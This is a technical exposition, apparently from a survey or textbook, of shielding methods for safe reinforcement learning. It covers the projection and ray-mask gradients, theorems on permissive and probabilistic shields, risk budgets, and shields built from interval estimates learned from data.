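Some newer algorithms learn from a simulator that can report how a small change in an action would change the reward. They do not have to estimate this from many trials, but a shield between the policy and the simulator can block the information. By the chain rule, the effect of the proposed action on the reward is

$$\frac{\partial r}{\partial a}=\frac{\partial r}{\partial a^\varphi}\,\frac{\partial a^\varphi}{\partial a}.$$

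For the continuous car at 20 m and 10 m/s, projection turns every proposal between 1.75 and 2 into 1.75. A small change in the proposal doesn't change the projected action, so the last factor is zero. If braking gently would earn more reward, the agent cannot learn this from the gradient. With several action variables, projection removes only the part of the gradient that points in the direction of the correction.

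Walter and colleagues built what they describe as the first effective safeguard for this type of learning. One remedy is to add a term $c\,\lVert a^\varphi-a\rVert^2$, with a small constant $c$, to the quantity the learner minimizes, which pulls the proposal back towards the verified set. Another is a "ray mask", which moves every action towards the centre of the verified set by an amount that depends on how much room there is in that direction. In the car example, a proposal of 2 becomes 1.75 and a proposal of 1.9 becomes about 1.66, so the agent can tell them apart. But the ray mask also alters safe actions, so holding speed becomes gentle braking at about 0.09 m/s².

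They tested both on a pendulum, a quadrotor and a household energy system with a battery and a heat pump, with ten seeds each. On the quadrotor, plain projection lowered the mean return from −157 to −333, and the ray mask lowered it to −251. Projection with the extra term did about as well as training without a shield. On the pendulum, which has a single action variable, two of ten runs with plain projection never learned the task, compared with one of ten without a shield. On the energy system, the ray mask instead improved the mean return from about −114,000 to −8,800, possibly because smaller gradients made learning more stable in a noisy environment.

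In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) study the same loss of information, which they call action aliasing, in algorithms that estimate gradients from experience. They prove that, under mild assumptions, the best achievable return is the same whether the projection is treated as part of the environment or as the last layer of the policy. In their experiments, aliasing did more damage when the projection was part of the policy, because the zero then enters the gradient directly. When the projection is part of the environment, the critic learns only approximately that several proposals have the same result. With a suitable penalty, the policy version matched or beat the environment version in a range of tasks.

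### Whether shielding costs performance

Oh and colleagues proved that the most permissive shield does not prevent the agent from discovering the best policy that is certain never to fail. Their result addresses the common objection that a shield keeps the agent from discovering the best behaviour.

Let $\sigma(s,a)$ be the action the shield executes when the agent proposes $a$. Oh and colleagues call a shield perfect if, in every state of the largest control invariant set, $\sigma(s,a)$ is always a safe action and $\sigma(s,a)=a$ whenever $a$ is safe. Such a shield uses the largest safety function, for which $A_\varphi(s)=A_s(s)$. The theorem also assumes that every episode starts in the largest control invariant set, that rewards are bounded, and that the transition function, reward and shield do not change over time. The discount factor must be below 1, so that later rewards count for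 less.

The theorem has three parts. First, every trajectory during training is safe, whatever the learning algorithm does. Second, an algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs of this kind also converges with the shield in place, because the environment and a fixed shield together form another MDP. The algorithm's other conditions, such as trying actions often enough, still have to hold. Third, if the agent's policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best return in the shielded environment, that policy and the shield together come within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy's return.

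The proof of the last part compares two equations. In the shielded environment, the best return $V(s)$ satisfies

$$V(s)=\max_{a\in A}\Bigl\{r(s,\sigma(s,a))+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s,\sigma(s,a),s')\,V(s')\Bigr\}.$$

For an agent that may choose only safe actions and has no shield, it satisfies

$$V(s)=\max_{a\in A_s(s)}\Bigl\{r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,V(s')\Bigr\}.$$

As $a$ runs through all actions, $\sigma(s,a)$ runs through exactly the safe ones, so the two maxima are equal. Each equation has only one bounded solution, because applying its right-hand side to two candidates multiplies the distance between them by at most $\gamma < 1$. The best returns are therefore the same.

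In state (3, 2), for example, braking gives an undiscounted return of −4 and holding speed gives −3. A projecting shield replaces accelerating with holding speed, so the shielded agent's three choices return −4, −3 and −3. The maximum is −3, the same as for an agent that can only brake or hold speed. If the shield instead replaced accelerating with braking or holding speed, each with equal probability, accelerating would return −3.5 on average and the maximum would still be −3.

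### A test with imperfect shields

Oh and colleagues tested the idea in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks. A two-wheeled robot had to reach a goal among pillars in one task and drive fast around a circle inside walls in another. Its observations had 72 and 40 dimensions, respectively, which is too many to compute the largest safe set on a grid. They instead trained one neural network as a backup policy and another to estimate whether a state was safe.

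One shield simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the backup, and allowed the action only if the robot came to a stop safely. The other used only the learned safety estimate. With five random seeds for each method, the simulating shield had no violations in either task. The shield that used the learned estimate had some, but fewer than both a constrained algorithm with a cost budget and a method that ended the episode after a violation.

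With either shield, final returns matched or exceeded those of the comparison methods. On the circle task, the robot with the simulating shield learned much faster and ended with the highest return. This is probably because the shield kept the robot away from the walls, so more of its limited training went to useful driving. The theorem does not predict a higher return, since an agent without safety constraints can in principle do anything a safe agent can.

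Neither shield was perfect in the sense of the theorem. The simulating shield blocks safe actions whenever the learned backup fails to stop the robot, and the other shield sometimes allows unsafe actions. The experiment therefore shows that a reasonably permissive shield can work well on two tasks, which is separate from what the theorem proves.

### Where shielding does have a cost

A conservative shield can permanently lower the best achievable return. For example, the safety function from an earlier section verifies only actions that leave the car at speed 0 or 1. It is sound, but with it the car needs seven steps to park from (6, 0) instead of five. The proof by Oh and colleagues still works if $A_\varphi(s)$ replaces $A_s(s)$, but it then shows only that the agent can learn the best policy this shield allows. That policy has a return of −7, and more training cannot raise it to −5.

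Even the most permissive shield lowers the achievable reward if the best policy involves some risk. In a second demonstration by Könighofer and colleagues, wind could push a delivery drone into a building. Because the strictest shield allowed no risk, the drone flew all the way around the buildings and had a lower final reward than with shields that accepted a small risk. This result is consistent with the theorem, which compares the shielded agent with the best *safe* policy.

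The theorem also doesn't cover how long learning takes, which Oh and colleagues leave for later work. In the benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues, shielded agents learned about as fast as unshielded ones or faster. Könighofer and colleagues warn that shielding can also slow learning, because experience of unsafe states can help an agent generalize and a restrictive shield may keep it from exploring thoroughly. Restricting actions can also add computing time. In the pendulum experiments of Walter and colleagues, training took about 4.5 to 5 times as long with projection and 7.5 to 10 times as long with the ray mask. They solved the optimization problems with general-purpose software, so faster code would reduce these times.

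### Removing the shield after training

An agent that is optimal with a shield can be terrible without it. In the shielded environment, accelerating and holding speed at (3, 2) have the same result, so the agent has no reason to prefer one over the other. At (1, 2) and (0, 1), braking is the only verified action, and all three proposals have the same result. A policy that follows the five-step drive and breaks these ties at random is therefore optimal under the theorem. Without the shield, it avoids the wall with probability

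$$\frac12\times\frac13\times\frac13=\frac1{18},$$

so it crashes in about 94% of drives. The untrained agent that picked among the three actions at random crashed in about 89%.

An intervention penalty breaks the ties by reducing the agent's reward when it proposes a blocked action. A perfectly trained agent would then propose only verified actions and would not need the shield. But training is never perfect, and the agent has no experience of what happens when it makes a mistake.

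Masking has the same problem for another reason. The agent never tries a masked action, so training doesn't teach its network when that action would be a mistake. Zabounidis and colleagues found that performance collapsed when they removed the masks. They then also trained the network to predict which actions were valid, and used these predictions as a mask after training. The agent scored 43.2 with the predicted masks and 43.9 with the true ones. That is a good result for a game, but it loses the hard guarantee because a learned predictor is not a sound safety function.

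Adding a shield only after training keeps the agent safe, but according to *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, the agent may then perform poorly, swing back and forth at the edge of the safe set, or get stuck and never finish its task. It learned a route that the shield now blocks, and it may never have practised the alternatives. Oh and colleagues therefore advise training with the most permissive shield available and keeping the same shield afterwards.

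## When some risk has to be accepted

A hard guarantee is no help in a state where every action carries some risk. Suppose the braking car slips one extra cell on 10% of its moves and has reached (1, 2). It will crash if it holds its speed or accelerates, but if it brakes, it will crash only when it slips. The safety function returns 0 for all three actions, even though braking avoids a crash 90% of the time.

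Könighofer and colleagues give the example of sensors and actuators, which rarely fail, but whose failure can be catastrophic. Under a worst-case model in which they can fail at any moment, the agent may have no safe action. The designer can instead accept a small probability of failure and set a limit on it, but it is hard to enforce that limit without also blocking policies that respect it.

### The lowest achievable risk

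Let $\beta(s)$ be the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from $s$ if the agent acts as safely as possible, and $\beta(s,a)$ the same probability if the agent first takes action $a$. Then

$$\beta(s,a)=\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,\beta(s'),\qquad \beta(s)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s\notin S_s,\\ \min_a \beta(s,a) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If these equations have several solutions, $\beta$ is the smallest one. For example, a stationary car stays in the same state, so the equations alone would also allow values above 0 there.

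The natural safety function for a limit $p$ returns 1 if $\beta(s,a)\le p$ and 0 otherwise. With $p=0$, it is the largest safety function from the earlier sections. At (3, 2), with a 10% chance of a slip on each move, the three actions have very different risks:

| Action at (3, 2) | Without a slip (90%) | With a slip (10%) | $\beta(s,a)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (brake) | (2, 1), risk 0 | (1, 1), risk 0 | 0 |
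| 0 (hold speed) | (1, 2), risk 0.1 | (0, 2), risk 1 | 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19 |
| +1 (accelerate) | (0, 3), risk 1 | crash | 1 |

The car can therefore hold its speed under a limit of 0.2 but not under 0.1. Even the lower limit makes the task easier than it was under the hard guarantee. A car standing at (1, 0) could never move forward under that guarantee, but now it can, and it parks successfully in 90% of attempts.

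A program usually computes $\beta$ by starting with 0 for every safe state and applying the equations repeatedly. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out that this approaches the true values from below, so stopping early underestimates the risk. In the car example, the first estimate for holding speed at (3, 2) is 0, because neither possible next state is a crash. It reaches 0.19 only in the next round. A sound shield needs an upper bound, which methods such as interval iteration provide.

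Könighofer and colleagues often count only failures within the next $h$ steps. An event with a small probability at every step is almost certain to happen eventually, so with no time limit the test would block nearly as many actions as a hard guarantee. They suggest setting $h$ to the length of the mission, the expected battery life or the time a safety procedure takes. Even with a limit per mission, the risk still adds up over repeated missions.

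### Why a limit on each action does not limit the total

Könighofer and colleagues illustrate the problem with a four-step example. At each step, the agent chooses between a safe action, A, and an action, B, that fails with probability 0.1. The designer wants the probability of failure over the four steps to be at most 0.1, so the agent may choose B at most once.

At the first step, B passes the test. It fails with probability 0.1, and if it succeeds, the agent can choose A from then on, so $\beta(s,B)=0.1$. The same calculation applies at the second step, the third and the fourth. An agent that chooses B every time therefore never meets any resistance from the shield, and it fails with probability

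$$1-0.9^4\approx 0.34.$$

The test checks whether the agent could stay within the limit by acting as safely as possible from now on, but nothing makes it do so. The risks it has already survived no longer count, so each step starts with the full risk allowance.

The proof for hard guarantees also relied on every possible next state having a verified action. This can fail with a limit of 0.2. Holding speed at (3, 2) passes, but one time in ten it leads to (0, 2), where no action passes.

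Könighofer and colleagues consider three rules for the second step of the chain. The shield can allow B, which leads to the 34%. It can allow B only if the agent did not choose B at the first step, but such rules tend to be conservative and hard to compute, and they penalize the agent for risks that turned out well. Or it can always block B, but in other systems that rule may block every action even though safe policies exist.

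They choose the first rule and acknowledge its downside. The rule is reasonable if the aim is to keep a safe way out available at every moment, but it does not justify promising before takeoff that the drone's flight has at most a 10% chance of failing.

Dividing the limit among the steps does support such a promise. *RECREG* gives each step its own limit and requires these limits to add up to no more than the total limit. For an episode of $T$ steps, each limit can be $p/T$. The probability of at least one failure is never more than the sum of the individual failure probabilities, so the risk over the whole episode is at most $p$ if the backup policy carries no risk of its own. Otherwise, the bound is $p$ plus the backup policy's risk from the starting state.

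This division can waste much of the allowance. In the chain, each step may carry a risk of only 0.025, so the shield never allows B, even though choosing B once would be acceptable. Giving one step the whole allowance would permit B only at that step.

### The drone in the wind

A threshold on each action can still be useful in practice. In Könighofer and colleagues' wind demonstration from the previous section, the wind had a 5% probability of displacing the delivery drone. The shields looked 20 steps ahead and used limits of 0, 0.03 and 0.05.

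Without a shield, the drone learned the shortest and narrowest route, which had a relatively high risk of hitting a building. With limits of 0.03 and 0.05, it kept slightly further from the buildings but still flew between them, instead of taking the long way around as it did with a limit of 0.

Lower limits led to fewer crashes during training. With either of the two positive limits, the drone also learned faster and earned more reward than it did without a shield. A small positive limit allowed the useful route but blocked the riskiest ones, so the drone had less to explore.

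The results show the accumulated number of crashes, not the proportion of flights that ended in one, so they do not establish whether the drone's crash risk stayed within 3% or 5% per flight. The chain example shows that the shield does not guarantee this.

### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

A better shield would keep the total risk below the limit and never interfere with a policy that already meets it. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, by Heck, Macák and colleagues, proves that such a shield exists when the limit is 0. It also proves that for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state MDP in which no shield has both properties.

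The proof for a limit of 0.5 uses an example in which the agent moves at random from the start state to state L or state R, each with probability 0.5. In both states, the agent can choose a safe action or a fatal one. The two remaining states are success and failure. A policy that chooses the fatal action only in L, or only in R, fails with probability 0.5, which is within the limit. A policy that chooses it in both states always fails.

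Suppose the reckless policy reaches L and proposes the fatal action. The shield has two options:

- If it blocks the action, it also blocks the policy that is fatal only in L. Both policies have behaved identically so far, and the shield cannot see what they would have done in R. It therefore interferes with an acceptable policy.
- If it allows the action, it must block the fatal action in R, or the reckless policy would exceed the limit. But then it also blocks the policy that is fatal only in R, which is acceptable too.

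A longer memory would not help, because the theorem already covers shields that record the agent's entire path, including the probability with which it chose each action. These shields still lack information about what the agent would have done on the branch it did not reach.

The same construction works for a limit of 0.1. Suppose chance leads directly to failure with probability 0.05, to L and R with probability 0.05 each, and to success otherwise. Choosing the fatal action in one of the two states gives a total risk of 0.1, and choosing it in both gives 0.15. But with a limit of 0, the conflict disappears, because the fatal action is unacceptable in L whatever the agent would do in R.

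A safe shield for the fork has to divide the allowance between the branches. It can allow the fatal action with probability at most $x$ in L and at most $1-x$ in R, for any $x$ from 0 to 1. The total risk is then at most

$$0.5x+0.5(1-x)=0.5.$$

Heck and colleagues call a safe shield saturated if it cannot allow any further policy without becoming unsafe. Each value of $x$ gives a different saturated shield, and the best one depends on where taking the risk earns more reward. Under a hard guarantee, the engineer can compute the most permissive shield without knowing the task. With a positive limit on risk, the engineer has to consider safety and performance together.

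### Assuming the best or the worst about the other branches

A shield that sees only one branch can make an assumption about the others. Heck and colleagues' optimistic shield works as if the agent would act as safely as possible everywhere else. It adds up the extra risk along the path so far,

$$\sum_{k=0}^{t} m_k\bigl(\beta(s_k,d_k)-\beta(s_k)\bigr),$$

where $d_k$ is the agent's choice at step $k$, which may be random, and $m_k$ is the probability, seen from the start, that the agent would follow this path as far as step $k$. The shield allows a new choice if the sum remains at or below $p-\beta(s_0)$, the part of the limit that is not already unavoidable. Otherwise, it restricts the agent to the safest actions.

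This works well in the four-step chain. Choosing B at the first step uses up the allowance of 0.1. The agent reaches the second step with probability 0.9, so choosing B again would add 0.09 to the risk, and the shield blocks it.

The optimistic shield fails at the fork. Choosing the fatal action in L adds only 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so the shield allows it. The calculation in R is the same, so the reckless policy passes unchanged. In general, this shield never interferes with an acceptable policy, but it does not always keep the total risk within the limit.

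The pessimistic shield works as if the agent would act as dangerously as possible everywhere else. It gives the agent credit whenever a choice reduces the highest possible probability of failure, and allows risky choices once the credit is large enough. It always keeps the total risk within the limit, but it blocks many acceptable policies. At the fork, it blocks the fatal action in both states.

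In the chain, the highest possible risk is about 0.344, so the agent needs a credit of 0.244 to bring it down to the limit of 0.1. Choosing A at the first three steps earns credits of 0.073, 0.081 and 0.090, which add up to just enough. The pessimistic shield therefore allows B only at the fourth step, after three safe choices.

### Building a shield from recorded choices

Heck and colleagues also construct shields that are safe but less cautious than the pessimistic one. They start with a shield that allows only the safest actions and go through a record of choices the agent has made, each stored with the path that led to it. For each choice, a program calculates the highest probability of failure that any policy could have if the shield also allowed that choice. The program adds the choice to the shield only if this probability is within the limit.

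The result at the fork depends on the order of the record. If the fatal action in L comes first, the program adds it, and the worst case rises to 0.5. The program then rejects the fatal action in R, because adding it would raise the worst case to 1. As the record grows, the shield approaches a saturated one.

An engineer can build such a shield offline, from a log, or online, while the agent runs. The online version starts with no record and blocks each new risky choice the first time, but may allow it in later episodes.

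The shield has to wait until the episode is over to update. Suppose it updated as soon as the agent proposed a choice. If chance sent the agent to L, the shield would immediately permit the fatal action there, and it would do the same if chance sent the agent to R. The reckless policy would then always fail, even though every shield would be safe on its own.

Heck and colleagues tested the shields on four small models. The table shows the results for a delivery drone with a limit of 0.2. The model had 1,859 states, and the agent pursued reward without regard for safety.

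| Shield | Probability of failure | Choices allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.240 | 100% |
| Classical, no avoidable risk | 0 | 21% |
| Threshold on the added risk of each action | 0.240 | 100% |
| Optimistic | about 0.24 | 100% |
| Pessimistic | 0 | 21% |
| Constructed online | 0.160 | 54% |
| Constructed offline | 0.200 | 66% |
| Constructed offline, without memory of the path | 0.054 | 24% |

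The offline shield used the full allowance and permitted about three times as many choices as the classical shield. The threshold shield never intervened, because no single action added enough risk to trigger it. It did worse in a power-management task, where the agent had to serve requests before a battery ran out. With a limit of 0.01, it again allowed every action, and the probability of failure was 0.479.

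A threshold can also be relative, allowing an action only if its risk is at most a fixed multiple of the lowest achievable risk. Where the lowest achievable risk is 0, any multiple of it is also 0, so only actions with zero risk are allowed. At (3, 2), for example, the car would always have to brake. In all the tests by Heck and colleagues, the relative threshold behaved exactly like the classical shield.

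The constructed shields depend on a useful record. For a drone that chose its actions at random, even with a million recorded steps, the offline shield allowed only 72% of choices, the same as the classical shield. A constructed shield that used only the current state, not the path, allowed 81%. The offline shield probably did no better than the classical one because a random agent rarely repeats a path, so a choice recorded on one path seldom applies again.

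### Putting the remaining risk in the state

Another solution is to make the agent decide in advance how to divide the allowed risk. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* extends each state with a number $q$, the highest probability of failure allowed from that state onward. An episode starts in $(s_0,p)$, where $p$ is the full limit.

At each step, the agent chooses an action, or a probability for each action, and announces a budget $\alpha(s')$ for every possible next state. The shield accepts the choice only if it meets two conditions:

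$$\alpha(s')\ge\beta(s')\ \text{ for every } s',\qquad \sum_a \pi(a)\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,\alpha(s')\le q.$$

Here $\pi(a)$ is the probability of choosing action $a$. The first condition means that the agent cannot announce a risk budget for the next state below the lowest risk achievable from that state. The second means that the average announced budget over possible outcomes cannot exceed the current budget. An unsafe state has $\beta(s')=1$, so the full probability of reaching it counts toward this average.

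In the four-step chain with a limit of 0.1, choosing A leaves the budget at 0.1. Choosing B requires

$$0.1\times 1+0.9\,\alpha\le 0.1,$$

so the budget after a successful B is 0, and the agent has to choose A from then on.

With a limit of 0.2, the budget after the first B is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.111. This is enough for a second B, which leaves about 0.012. With that budget, the agent can choose B a third time with a probability of only about 12%.

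Choosing randomly between actions can also help the car. At (3, 2) with a budget of 0.15, the car can't always hold its speed, because that requires a budget of 0.19. But it can hold its speed with a probability of up to 0.15/0.19, or about 79%, and brake otherwise.

Induction on the number of steps shows that the total risk stays within the limit. Let $F_n(s,q)$ be the probability that an agent starting in a safe state $s$ with budget $q$ fails within $n$ steps. For $n=0$ this is 0, which is at most $q$. Suppose that $F_n(s,q) \le q$ for every safe state $s$ and budget $q$. The probability of failure within $n+1$ steps is the average of $F_n(s',\alpha(s'))$ over the next states, with failed states counted as 1. This is no more than the average of the announced budgets, which is at most $q$. The bound therefore holds for every $n$, and so also without a time limit.

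### Why this does not contradict the impossibility result

At the fork, the agent must announce its budgets for both L and R before the random transition to one of them. The fatal action requires a budget of 1, and the average of the two budgets may not exceed 0.5. If the agent assigns 1 to L, it must therefore assign 0 to R. The reckless policy would require 1 for both, so the shield rejects it at the start.

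Both acceptable policies remain available, each with its own announcement. The shield can therefore distinguish between policies that behave identically on the path so far, unlike the kind of shield that Heck and colleagues study. Their theorem still holds for those shields, but the budget method avoids the problem by requiring more information from the agent.

Every policy that meets the limit has a counterpart with the same return in the larger MDP. In the counterpart, the agent announces the original policy's true probability of failure from each next state. These probabilities satisfy both conditions because the risk from a state is the average of the risks from the states that follow it. If $\beta$ is exact, the best policy with the shield is the best of all policies that meet the limit.

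If an upper bound on $\beta$ replaces the exact values, the best return approaches the same optimum as the bound tightens, provided some policy has a risk strictly below the limit. If the limit equals the lowest achievable risk from the starting state, even a slight overestimate makes the task look impossible.

A policy trained without budgets can run under this shield only after someone works out the policy's probability of failure from each state it may reach. The method is therefore better suited to an agent that learns with the shield from the beginning than to an existing agent that needs a safety filter.

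### Learning to spend the budget

The larger MDP is also harder to learn, because the budget is a continuous variable and the agent has to choose budgets for the next states as well as an action. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports tests of a shielded agent trained with PPO under limits between 0.001 and 0.05. The agent stayed within the limit throughout training, and in four grid worlds its reward came close to the maximum of 1.

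The shielded agent usually learned slightly more slowly than an agent without a shield. The difference was larger in two tasks where the agent had to get past lava while 4% of its moves went in a random direction. The unshielded agent quickly learned to walk straight ahead. That route was too risky under the shielded agent's risk limit of 0.01, so it had to find a bridge or a way around. The shielded agent still needed at most 100,000 steps in any test.

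Two constrained algorithms learned to stay within the limits but earned much less reward. When the researchers raised the limit to 0.5, one of them learned good policies in two of the tasks, though much more slowly than the shielded agent.

*ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) extends the budget to expected costs and removes the need for a model. It illustrates the value of random choices with a task in which one action has a reward and a cost of 1, the other has neither, and the limit on expected cost is 0.5. The best policy chooses each action half the time, but a classical shield would always block the costly one. The method estimates the lowest achievable cost with a neural network, so its bound on the expected cost depends on the network's accuracy.

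The earlier budget method has no such error term, but it needs the correct probabilities. If the car slips on 12% of its moves instead of 10%, holding speed at (3, 2) has a risk of about 0.23, which exceeds a limit of 0.2. This change would not affect a hard guarantee. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses risk budgets when the transition probabilities are uncertain, a central problem when the agent has to learn the model from data.

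## When the model has to be learned from data

The risk limits in the previous section assume that the engineer knows the exact transition probabilities. In practice, someone has to estimate them, for example by driving a car and counting how often it slips, and the shield has to allow for errors in the estimates.

### Widening a safe set

In SafeMDP, the 2016 algorithm from *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, the agent by contrast knows exactly where each action leads but not which states or actions are safe. Each state has a safety feature, a number that must stay at or above a threshold $h$, and the agent can measure it only by visiting the state. The agent starts with a small set of states or state-action pairs known to be safe.

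To judge a state it has not visited, the agent assumes that the feature changes smoothly. If $l(s')$ is a lower confidence limit on the feature at a safe state $s'$, $d(s,s')$ is the distance to a new state $s$, and $L$ is the fastest the feature can change, then $s$ is safe if

$$l(s')-L\,d(s,s')\ge h.$$

For example, if the feature at $s'$ is at least 5 units above the threshold and changes by at most 2 units per metre, every state within 2.5 metres is safe. The agent adds such a state to its safe set only if it can get there from the current set and return through states that also pass the test. It then measures the most uncertain of the safe states that might help enlarge the set. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the agent never visits an unsafe state, and after finitely many measurements it has found every state it can safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy.

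The researchers simulated a rover on 120 by 70 metres of Martian terrain with a crater it could enter but not leave. SafeMDP explored more than 80% of the safely reachable area without an unsafe action. Without the rule that the rover must be able to return, it soon got stuck. Without the safety threshold, it crossed the edge of the crater and eventually attempted an unsafe action. The theorem doesn't cover these runs, because the researchers used narrower confidence intervals than it requires. They also had to tune the smoothness settings to get both safety and useful exploration. A narrow crevasse between two measured points would break the smoothness assumption, and the agent would have no warning.

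### Intervals instead of estimates

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) describes a model for cases where the transition probabilities are unknown. It replaces each exact distribution with a set of possible ones. In the simplest version, an interval MDP, each probability has a lower and an upper limit.

If the braking car makes the same move 100 times and slips 5 times, the best estimate of the slip probability is 5%. The Clopper–Pearson method, a standard way to calculate a confidence interval for a proportion, gives a 95% interval from 1.6% to 11.3%. If the true probability were above 11.3%, the car would slip 5 times or fewer in less than 2.5% of such experiments.

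Hoeffding's inequality gives a simpler formula. The interval extends on either side of the observed proportion by

$$\eta=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\tau)}{2n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of observations and $\tau$ the chance that the interval is wrong. With $n=100$ and $\tau=0.05$, $\eta$ is 13.6 percentage points, so the interval runs from 0 to 18.6%. It is wider because the same formula has to work for every probability, including those near one half, where counts vary most.

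The shield then assumes the worst probabilities that the intervals allow. If $I$ is the set of transition functions that fit the intervals, the lowest achievable risk after action $a$ becomes

$$\beta(s,a)=\max_{T\in I}\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,\beta(s').$$

At (3, 2), holding speed is safe only if the car makes two moves without a slip, so the risk is $1-(1-q)^2$ for a slip probability of $q$. This is just under 10% if $q$ is the estimated 5%, and 21% if $q$ is 11.3%, the upper end of the interval. A shield that uses the estimate would allow the action under a risk limit of 10%, while one that uses the upper end would block it even under a limit of 20%.

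### A guarantee with two probabilities

The guarantee now contains the accepted risk $p$ and the probability $\delta$ that at least one interval is wrong. If all the intervals are right, each episode fails with probability at most $p$. If one is wrong, the shield may exceed the limit in every episode until someone rebuilds it. Counting both the data collection and the drive itself as random, the probability that a given episode fails is at most

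$$\delta+(1-\delta)p.$$

For $p=1\%$ and $\delta=5\%$ this is about 6%, so most of the bound comes from $\delta$. Reducing $p$ to 0.1% would barely change it.

$\delta$ has to cover all the intervals together. The car moves in 63 of its 84 state-action pairs, and each may have its own slip probability. If each interval has a 5% chance of being wrong, the 63 chances add up to more than 1, so their sum gives no useful bound on the chance that at least one interval is wrong. Even if the errors are independent, the chance that all 63 intervals are right may be as low as 4%.

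To keep $\delta$ at 5%, the engineer can allow each interval an error probability of 0.05/63, or about 0.08%, which makes the intervals wider. With 5 slips in 100 moves for every pair, the Clopper–Pearson upper limit rises from 11.3% to 16.6%, and the worst-case risk of holding speed at (3, 2) rises to about 30%. With 20 slips in 400 moves, the upper limit is 9.7% and the worst-case risk is 18.5%, so the action stays under a 20% limit. But collecting 400 moves for each of the 63 pairs requires 25,200 moves in total.

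Most of that effort comes from the number of pairs rather than the stricter confidence level. In Hoeffding's formula, the number of observations needed for a given width grows only with the logarithm of $1/\tau$. A model with a million transitions needs less than five times as many observations per pair as a single interval does, but it needs them for every pair.

Counting also cannot prove that a transition is impossible. After 100 moves without a slip, the 95% interval for the slip probability still reaches 3.6%. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a common workaround, which is to assume a minimum probability for every possible transition. If that minimum is 1%, 368 moves without a slip are enough to rule out slips at this confidence level. Without this assumption, the engineer must know the graph, meaning the list of possible transitions. For the car, knowing the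 graph reduces the transitions to consider from 2,436 to 147. The larger number counts every state and a crash as possible outcomes of every state-action pair.

### Three shields built from data

Three methods published in 2026 use such intervals but get their data in different ways. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses samples from a simulator. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen) starts from recorded data. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues) collects data while the agent learns.

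| Work | What must be known beforehand | Source of data | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* | The safety rule, and either the graph or a minimum transition probability | A simulator that can try every state-action pair | The total risk of a run, with a stated confidence |
| Galesloot and colleagues | The graph, the unsafe states, the target states and the reward | Records of an existing policy | The lowest achievable risk after each allowed action, with a stated confidence |
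| Brorholt and colleagues | The graph and the safe states | The agent's own training | Nothing in the default version |

The simulator-based method accepts safety rules in temporal logic and extends the risk budgets from the previous section. The agent still announces a budget for each possible next state, but the average of these budgets must now stay within the current budget even under the worst-case probabilities in the intervals. The researchers proved that every policy the shield admits is safe for all models that fit the intervals, and that every policy that is safe for all these models has an admitted counterpart. The shield is therefore no more restrictive than necessary given the data, and as the intervals shrink, the best admitted policy approaches the best safe one.

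They tested the shield on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and Pac-Man, with an overall confidence of 95% and between 10 and 20,000 samples per state-action pair. The measured risk stayed within the limit, and reward rose with the number of samples, nearly reaching that of a shield that used the true probabilities. A shield that used plain estimates often exceeded the limit when samples were few, but frequently earned more reward. In a slippery version of Pac-Man, small samples left the intervals so wide that no shield could meet the limit. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, too few to measure a small risk precisely, so the proof is better evidence of safety than the tests.

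Galesloot and colleagues work on offline learning, in which the agent learns only from recorded data and tries nothing before deployment. Safe policy improvement, an established method, starts from the policy that produced the data and changes it only where there are enough data. It assumes that the original policy was safe. Their shield removes this assumption by blocking actions whose worst-case risk is too high, including actions the original policy used. It is a threshold shield, so it does not limit the total risk of an episode.

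The experiments used four benchmarks with 26 to about 118,000 states and were each repeated 1,000 times. With small datasets, the shielded methods performed better than the unshielded ones, both on average and in their worst 1% of runs. With large datasets, the two performed similarly. In the largest benchmark, a form of Pac-Man, the worst 1% of shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run at every dataset size. On a frozen lake with holes, small datasets produced policies that avoided the holes but never reached the goal. In some benchmarks, more data made the shielded version of the original policy worse, because narrower intervals let more actions pass the fixed threshold.

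Hoeffding's inequality applies to an interval around the observed proportion, but the paper centres its intervals on an estimate that also includes a prior guess. With one of the paper's settings, 5 slips in 100 moves would give an estimate of 8.3% instead of 5%. The difference disappears with enough data, but for small datasets the stated confidence does not follow directly from the inequality.

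### Learning the shield during training

Brorholt and colleagues start with no data and no simulator that they can set to a chosen state. Every 1,000 episodes, their program recalculates the intervals and the shield from the agent's experience. The shield allows an action if, in the worst case, the agent can keep its risk over the next 100 steps to at most 5%. If no action meets this limit, the shield allows those that are almost as safe as the safest one.

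At first, the intervals are so wide that nearly every action looks unsafe. The shield blocks actions with too little data as well as those known to be dangerous, and a blocked action never produces the data that could show it is safe. The researchers therefore let the agent bypass the shield and pick a random action 5% of the time. This solves the exploration problem but gives up the safety guarantee during training. In a 100-step episode, the probability of at least one such random choice is above 99%.

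Another reason the default version has no formal guarantee is that it uses linearly updating intervals, a method from *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (2022) that combines earlier intervals with new counts. These need less data and can follow a changing environment, but they have no stated confidence after a finite number of observations. Brorholt and colleagues also tried intervals based on Hoeffding's inequality, which sometimes remained too wide to be useful. A guarantee for all of training would also have to divide $\delta$ among the successive shields, since each update adds a chance of error.

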